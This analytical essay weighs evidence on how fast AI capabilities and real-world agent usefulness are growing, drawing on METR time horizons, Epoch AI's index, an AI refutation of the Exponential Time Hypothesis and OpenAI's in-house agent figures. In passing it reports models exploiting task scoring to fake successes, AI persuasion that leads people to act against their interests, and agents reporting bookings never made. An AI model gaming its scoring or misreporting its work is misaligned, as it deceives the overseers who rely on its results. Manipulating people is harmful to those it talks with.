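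METR begins by timing people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to finish self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. It then averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it relies on expert estimates. In March 2026 the collection held about 230 tasks from about 80 families, according to METR (2026). Each AI system attempts every task several times and either passes or fails, and METR fits a curve to the results:

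chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that it completed 25-minute tasks 80% of the time. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

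A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long an AI system works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Narayanan's distinction between dependable and random success therefore applies here too. A firm could safely hand over the tasks on which GPT-5 always succeeds if it knew which ones they were.

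The table gives METR's estimates for leading systems. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure.

| METR's estimate | System | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | About 50 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 hour 50 minutes |
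| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026, corrected in March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold growth a year.

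Most of this acceleration was visible well before November. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's fit to models released after 2023 gave 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies inside that interval. It confirms that the trend is faster than it used to be but does not show that it sped up again during 2026.

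Even people who follow these figures closely have found the pace hard to judge. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though the tasks have changed, so the comparison is imperfect.

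### Why the measurement is getting harder

The older tasks became too easy for the best models. Opus 4.6 succeeded so often that METR's 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, which is partly why the November estimate uses longer ones.

Testing models on longer tasks is expensive. An evaluator who times two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours has to pay for 3,200 hours of work before testing any model. Long tasks also give a model more chances to exploit the scoring instead of doing the work. Metavert reports that reviewers who checked runs on tasks longer than eight hours judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate for this reason.

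The estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty and for people who attempted a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

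Because horizons double every 3.6 months, even if METR's figures were 2.3 times too high, the best models would reach a true horizon of 27 hours only about four months later than reported. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and affect the trend as well.

Equal proportional increases in task length do not bring equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. For AI, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a two-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rose much as METR assumes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30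 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This undermines comparisons with the models of 2023 and 2024, but it does not explain the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already past 30 minutes.

### A jump or a faster trend?

The research group Epoch AI takes a broader approach with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. A simple average would not work, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and older benchmarks become too easy.

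Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the statistical method for a companion index of mathematics, scaled to be comparable with the main one. The method, called item response theory, gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates them together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two:

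chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%. If one model has taken an easy test and a harder one, and another has taken only the harder one, their results on the harder test are enough to place both on the same scale.

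Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, a score Epoch AI later revised to 169. In the 11 November 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Epoch AI had put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. At that rate, the top score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026. The actual top score was about six points higher, or around five months ahead of the trend.

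Epoch AI examined whether such gains amounted to an acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for "reasoning" models and one for the rest. For the time horizon, the lines were fitted to its logarithm, so they represent exponential growth. The reasoning models of late 2024 brought a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as the models without reasoning.

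There was both a jump and a faster trend, but the jump was two years ago, and the measures have mostly followed the steeper line since. Fable 5.2's lead over that trend is too recent, and depends too much on the scale, to establish another jump. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Two extra points on an index might be a small improvement at one level and a large one at another.

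The fourth measure, the benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions, though it also had only about a year of earlier data to compare against. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct results.

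METR's November tests included work that no computer can check, and models did worse on it. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness may not last.

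### New science before 2029

Formal proofs are the clearest case of work a computer can check, and AI has already exceeded both camps' expectations there. In the joint statement of November 2025, they wrote that AI probably wouldn't be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. Less than a year later, AI systems at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that much of theoretical computer science had relied on since 1999.

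The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values meets every condition. Trying every assignment can take 2^n steps, because each extra variable doubles the number of assignments. Researchers had found faster methods, but the number of steps still grew as 2 to the power of a fixed fraction of n. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that no method could avoid this kind of growth.

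To refute the hypothesis, someone had to find an algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows. An exponent equal to the square root of n would qualify, since it is a tenth of n with 100 variables and a thousandth of n with a million. The hypothesis is about how the difficulty grows, so the algorithm could be slow on small problems.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives such an algorithm, which also solves the harder problem of counting how many assignments meet the conditions. An internal Claude research model found the algorithm's core on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (fragments of words), or very roughly ten million words. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, together with results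 in mathematics and quantum physics.

People contributed before and after the discovery. They had posed the question and developed the theory around it, and Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works. Once the model had the algorithm, Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so people knew the theorem was true before anyone fully understood why. The website that hosts the paper labels it as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding as "some parts".

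A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. Its bound is weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper but is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

The algorithms have no practical use so far. Szeider calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's version beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so no computer will ever store a problem large enough to benefit. The refutation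 also leaves open whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. It mainly affects theory, because many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis and now need a different assumption.

If a mathematical discovery counts as science, the shared expectation failed more than two years early. The discovery is not an isolated case, since *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The joint statement did not limit "science" to work that needs observation or experiment, though that narrower definition could rescue the forecast. The refutation of a 27-year-old conjecture is also hard to describe as anything other than a discovery.

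Narayanan and Kapoor expected the slow part of discovery to be learning from people, organisations and the physical world. A proof requires no such learning, so the model could test its ideas without recruiting patients or waiting for a regulator. The refutation therefore removes a supposed limit on AI's reasoning but leaves those external limits in place. An AI system that independently discovered a drug and brought it through trials in a fraction of the usual time would challenge the thesis far more directly.

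The failed forecast is still some evidence for the abnormal-technology view. The AI 2027 team considered strong AGI in 2027 plausible, so it must have given early discoveries a higher probability than Narayanan and Kapoor did. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of such a discovery before 2029 had been 25% under the abnormal-technology view and 10% under the thesis, someone who began with even odds would move to 71% for the abnormal-technology view. Anyone who thinks both camps simply misjudged how well proofs suit current training methods would move less.

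### Forecasting and the limits of evidence

The essay's two explicit limits, in forecasting geopolitical events and in persuading people against their own interests, are harder to check than a proof. For forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on irreducible error, the part of a forecast's error that comes from chance in the events themselves. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is q and a forecaster says p, the average score is:

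(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

A forecaster can reduce only the part of the error that doesn't come from chance. If a governing party has a 70% chance of winning an election, given everything anyone could know beforehand, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.21. A human team that says 60% has an average error of 0.22. Even flawless AI could improve on the team by only 0.01, or less than 5%, because nearly all of the error comes from chance. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that good human teams are already roughly this close to the best possible score.

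Scott Alexander argues against placing the limit at the human level. His reason is that the best person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world, and better tools then raise the record further. He compares believing that today's best forecasters are near the limit to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

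The election example can show what must be true for Alexander to be right. Suppose the human team missed evidence that divides such elections into two groups. The governing party's chance is 95% in two thirds of them and 20% in the remaining third. The overall chance is still 70%, but a forecaster who can tell the groups apart scores about 0.085 on average instead of 0.21, because part of what looked like chance was missing information. An AI system that read every local newspaper and poll might find some of that information.

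In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the limit can move because it depends on the available data, and they write that better polling leads to better forecasts. They also object that Alexander treats human ability as a product of evolution. They argue that a computer gains a decisive advantage in chess by calculating far more positions than a person can, but that forecasting needs relatively simple calculations, so a trained team with modest software can extract nearly everything the data contain.

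The disagreement is therefore about whether AI can find useful evidence that a trained team would miss in the same data. Alexander's argument about records shows that forecasts could improve, but not by how much. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room for improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that the calculations are simple, but they do not demonstrate this for questions where the relevant clues are scattered across thousands of documents in several languages.

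The essay's claim is about trained people forecasting geopolitical events, so it would not be tested by an AI beating the general public or predicting share prices better than people do. The human team's tools matter just as much, because a team that could consult the AI could copy its forecasts and would rarely lose by much. The essay's wording is "simple automated tools", so the organisers would have to limit the team to something like polling averages and a program that combines its members' estimates.

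They would also need many questions. In the first election example, where AI's true advantage is 0.01, scores vary so much between elections that distinguishing the advantage from luck at the usual statistical standard would take about 340 independent questions of that kind. Calling one presidential election correctly would be almost no evidence that a model has an advantage. A larger advantage would take fewer questions to detect, and only a larger one would clearly be "meaningful" in the essay's sense.

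### Persuasion against a person's own interests

The case for a human limit is weaker in persuasion than in forecasting. Chance in world events limits forecasters, but a limit on persuaders would have to come from the listener's suspicion, habits, or friends' advice, or from the proposed act being a bad idea. These obstacles can be strong, but they are not evidence that the best human persuaders are already near the maximum. Alexander asks whether somebody who knew only their native village could have predicted persuaders like Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

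Few persuasion experiments are likely to test the prediction closely. A chatbot that changes participants' opinions about tax policy has persuaded them, but not to act against their own interests. If it convinces them to choose the wrong answer in a quiz, they have acted, but they usually lose little by it. A close test would need real stakes, and trained human persuaders with the same information and the same time to talk. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to run that experiment, so the strongest evidence may come from records of how often people lose money to AI-run scams and to comparable human ones. Those records would be messy, but they would cover real losses.

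In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened by September 2025. This is mild evidence that AI persuasion is less powerful than many people feared. It doesn't test their prediction, because a voter who changes party isn't necessarily acting against their own interests, and the lack of a visible effect may be due more to how campaigns used AI than to what AI can do.

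The prediction could also hold while AI persuasion does serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about how likely AI is to persuade someone in a single conversation, but a system only as convincing as an experienced salesperson could talk to a million people at once. A government worried about fraud would care more about the total number of people deceived.

AI's results in mathematics and programming don't settle either prediction, the one about forecasting or the one about persuasion. Developers can check a proof in minutes and use the result to train the next model, but an election forecast may take a year to resolve, and no responsible developer would reward a model for talking people into harming themselves. METR's judgment tasks are closer to forecasting and persuasion, though still quite different, and they give Narayanan and Kapoor some support because models did worse than people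 at judging philosophical arguments. That support will weaken if forecasting or persuasion turns out to resemble checkable work, for example if models can learn forecasting from large collections of past events.

### If ability was never the issue

Narayanan and Kapoor generally reply to impressive results by saying that their timelines never depended on a limit to AI's capabilities. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an unusually good example. AI solved a problem that experts had failed to solve for 27 years, but the result gives no business a reason to change what it does.

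Test scores are also a poor guide to usefulness in ordinary jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index on Epoch's own work, and neither met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that AI can handle only far shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than projections from METR's chart imply.

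The reply works for the economic half of the thesis but less well for the safety half, which depends on people keeping AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the two halves rest on largely different arguments and that a reader can accept one without the other. Both halves start from the premise that superintelligence is either impossible or incoherent, depending on the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor gave forecasting and persuasion as examples of abilities in which AI would not greatly outperform people.

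If AI clearly surpassed trained teams at both predicting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests, offices might still take decades to reorganise. But people would then be trying to supervise systems that could out-predict and manipulate them, and the reply that capability alone does not change society would no longer be enough. That reply is also weakest inside AI companies, where a new ability can be used immediately to build the next model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with most of the gain probably due to AI itself.

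## Do AI agents perform in real work as they do in tests?

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The best agents of late 2026 complete some test tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, but this doesn't establish that they can do an ordinary day's work for an employer. Most of the evidence comes from software and AI research, because programmers started using agents early.

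### What a coding benchmark leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor say that benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that a test can be accurate and repeatable yet measure something other than the ability people care about. SWE-Bench, for example, gives an AI system a real software fault and then runs the project's tests to see whether the repair works. The project's maintainers would also ask whether the new code is readable and follows their conventions. Maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). At that rate, a system that scored 80% on the benchmark would produce an acceptable change about 40% of the time.

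Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone understands well enough to take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging make up perhaps a third of the work. If an agent did that third ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the whole job would still take 70% as long. Narayanan thinks the other two parts may be growing as coding gets faster.

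The choice of tasks can also change the result within a single benchmark. When METR updated its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### Fifty steps at 98%

Average scores are especially misleading for agents, because an agent's mistakes build up over a long job. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step job right 98% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, its chance of finishing the job without an error is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

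A chatbot that answers 98% of questions correctly is useful because one wrong answer doesn't spoil the next, whereas an agent's mistake affects everything it does afterwards. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 98% to 99% would look like a small gain on a test, but in a job with 50 independent steps that must all succeed, it would raise the chance of finishing from 36% to 61%.

This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If it sometimes does, the formula becomes:

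chance of finishing = (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

Here e is the chance of an error at each step, c is the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs, and n is the number of steps. With a 2% chance of error and 50 steps, the results are:

- The agent repairs no errors: 36%
- It repairs half of them: 61%
- It repairs nine in ten: 90%

How many errors an agent can repair depends on the job. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, but an agent that has emailed a client the wrong contract cannot take it back. This may be why agents have managed some programming projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' time horizons suggested. Such projects have very precise specifications, so an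 agent can keep testing its work against them.

Errors in real jobs are also rarely independent. At the other extreme, an agent could get every step right in 98 jobs out of 100 and every step wrong in the other two. With the same 98% success rate per step, it would finish 98% of its jobs. Real agents fall between the two cases, so the 36% illustrates how mistakes build up and is not a forecast for any particular system.

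### Programmers with and without AI

A trial in which people do their own work avoids many of the problems with benchmarks. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces that would take an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

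The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Both the developers and outside experts had predicted a speed-up. The result became a popular argument against AI hype, but it applies to the tools of February to June 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025, collecting data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026). The newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI may have made no difference.

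METR considers the results unreliable, mostly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

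If developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the time saved. For example, if AI saves a developer 5% of the time on eight of ten equally long tasks and 60% on the other two, the true saving is 16%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, found some sign of this pattern. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

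METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as causing "material acceleration". That is probably right, but it is stated more confidently than the measurements justify, and METR bases its belief in a larger speed-up partly on conversations with participants. The follow-up is good evidence that the slowdown of early 2025 did not last, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gains are now. Repeating the study would be even harder, because many developers run several agents at once and do something else while they wait, so they can no longer say how long a single task took them.

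### Reliability improved less than accuracy

In these trials a programmer could catch the AI's mistakes. An agent that works alone has to be reliable, and Narayanan's team at Princeton set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It is the most cited concern about AI agents, so the team suspected it might explain some of the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for.

The researchers grouped ten to twelve measures under four headings: consistency, robustness to small changes, calibration (whether an agent can detect its own failures) and operational safety (how much damage those failures do). The last two largely determine whether anyone can correct the agent's mistakes.

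The team used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently do any two of three things: be general-purpose, work on high-stakes tasks, and work without supervision. A bank could let a general-purpose agent draft its loan decisions if an employee checked each one. To automate the work fully, the bank would need either a narrower system or a lower-stakes task.

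This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that reliability limits how fast capabilities turn into usable products. However, it comes from only two benchmarks, and Narayanan presented it in a July 2026 keynote, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were released. A percentage point of consistency may also not be worth the same as a percentage point of accuracy. An agent whose consistency rises from 90% to 95% gives half as many inconsistent results, which a firm might value more than a large rise in accuracy from a low base.

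Narayanan argues that developers should train agents for automation differently from agents for collaboration. A writer might want an assistant to suggest something new each time, but a payroll department would not. If companies have mostly optimised one kind of agent for both purposes, reliability could improve faster once they train the two separately.

### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI has begun to publish figures on how its own researchers use agents. The figures cover work that people needed done, and the researchers are expert users who face few of the barriers that slow a hospital or a law firm.

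The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

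OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's figures for work without human intervention. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, they completed 35%, up from 13%. A researcher who hands over a three-hour task can still expect to step in, or get nothing usable, slightly more than half the time.

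Agents' success rates varied widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code for running finished models. This gap fits Narayanan's expectation that reliability will improve separately in each kind of work, although harder coding tasks may explain some of it.

Uneven success also makes the trend hard to interpret. Suppose researchers delegated only those two kinds of work, and agents became no better at either. If monitoring grew from 30% of the tasks to 60%, the overall success rate would still rise from 41% to 57%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could instead hide some of the agents' improvement.

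Agents that fail half the time can still be very useful to people who can judge the results. Researchers complained to OpenAI about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. A researcher can throw away a failed experiment and lose little beyond the computing time.

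The figures give some support to both sides. Agents failed most of the three-hour tasks they were given inside the company that built them. Institutional caution cannot explain those failures, so they support the claim that test scores overstate usefulness. But the success rate doubled in seven months, which is a rapid improvement in real work even if a change in how people delegated tasks accounts for part of it.

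### How far apart are tests and real work?

The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures to criticise the best-known charts of AI progress. In September, his *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) had already argued against the expectation that recursive self-improvement would rapidly increase AI's abilities.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares two estimates of agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. One comes from work inside OpenAI and Google. The other converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizon expected on METR's tests. For the models Naam matches, the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google.

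Naam's conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model at the start of September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those at about 12 and 9 minutes.

METR's formula for time horizons gives a rough check on the figure for OpenAI. The calculation below uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of OpenAI's two ranges and fits METR's curve through the success rates for March and October.

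| Chance that the agent succeeds | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. Both are uncertain, because tasks this short lie far outside the two ranges and the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape. Naam also argues that OpenAI's in-house horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The table supports this, since that horizon barely changed in seven months. At 50% success, however, the horizon more than doubled, a rate of about one doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's benchmark horizons. OpenAI's agents apparently learned to do much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones,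 similar to what the Princeton team found.

One of the three objections Naam addresses in an addendum is that Epoch AI's index is a poor basis for estimating task lengths. This objection has some force, because his figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success looks far too high. When METR tested the best public models directly in November 2026, they reached at most 27 hours at 50% success, and horizons at 80% are much shorter. By tdo's figures, GPT-5's horizon at 80% was less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If the same proportion held for the models METR tested, the best would have a horizon of about five hours at 80% success. That is about 25 times Naam's 12 minutes for OpenAI, much closer to his ratio of 33 than to his ratio of 133. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours and the estimate in the table differ by a factor of about 12.

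Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's data. At METR's doubling time, a twelvefold gap is equivalent to about 13 months of progress. Epoch AI's index shows no lead close to that size, since it put Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models roughly level in November. Anthropic publishes the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, but no one can convert that share into a task length. The objection will therefore remain open until Anthropic publishes comparable success rates, as Naam urges it to.

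The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, while METR mostly uses tasks that a person has completed. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, the agents' horizons on the remaining tasks would be about four hours at 50% success and 45 minutes at 80%. The gap at 50% would shrink from twelvefold to between six- and sevenfold. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of Naam's gap, but probably not all of it.

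OpenAI's figures also have no human baseline. A colleague given a vaguely worded three-hour task will often come back with a question, but OpenAI's measure of work without intervention may count a similar exchange against an agent. METR's tasks state exactly what they require, so part of the gap may reflect how people delegate rather than what agents can do. OpenAI could measure that part by giving the same requests to human contractors who are not allowed to ask questions.

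Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project appears to have replied to Naam directly, but both had already published work that bears on his argument. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November report that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and Naam credits METR with understanding the gap and working to improve its tests. At the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that quantitative measures of AI were progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In July they revised this to about 75%.

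That lag explains only a small part of the gap between *AI 2027* and OpenAI's in-house results. After 18 months at 75% of the predicted pace, AI would be four and a half months behind the scenario. At METR's doubling time, its time horizon would then be a little less than half as long as predicted. Naam's ratios give a similar result. He puts the whole gap at a factor of 111 and the gap between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI at a factor of 33, so on his numbers *AI 2027* was too optimistic about benchmarks by a factor of about three.

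This also helps to reconcile Naam with Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation from Epoch AI's index is among those Naam criticises. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it. Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves while readers of their charts overestimate how much of a job it can do.

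How much Naam's gap matters to the *AI 2027* scenario depends on the success rate that AI research needs. If 50% is enough, because experts can discard failures with little effort, the gap only delays the scenario. An in-house horizon that doubled every five months would reach 27 hours in about a year and a half. If agents must succeed at least 80% of the time before a company will let them work unsupervised, the same data suggest a much longer wait, because at the pace in the table the horizon at 80% success would take about a year and a half to double once.

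### Agents on the market

The best data on how agents are used outside the laboratory concern Codex, which OpenAI launched in April 2025 as a tool for programmers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that its number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% used "skills", which are shared instructions for complex workflows. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and two of the academics were its paid contractors, so the company has an interest in the findings.

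Active users are better evidence than sign-ups, because they have at least returned to the product. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. But Johnston and colleagues counted requests, and the work requested may not have been completed. When OpenAI's own researchers used the company's best tools, the tools succeeded without help on only about a third of tasks lasting four to eight hours.

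The same caution applies to the amount of text that agents produce. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025. These employees clearly found a use for the tools, but that doesn't mean they did 13 times as much legal work. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use, while adoption elsewhere is lower and more uneven.

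Consumer assistants such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are closer to the product both camps had in mind when they asked whether AI could book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A large number of accounts does not show that an assistant passes this test, because someone might create an account, try one errand, and go back to booking flights by hand. It would be more useful to know what share of bookings the assistant makes as requested without help, and how often it reports a booking it never made.

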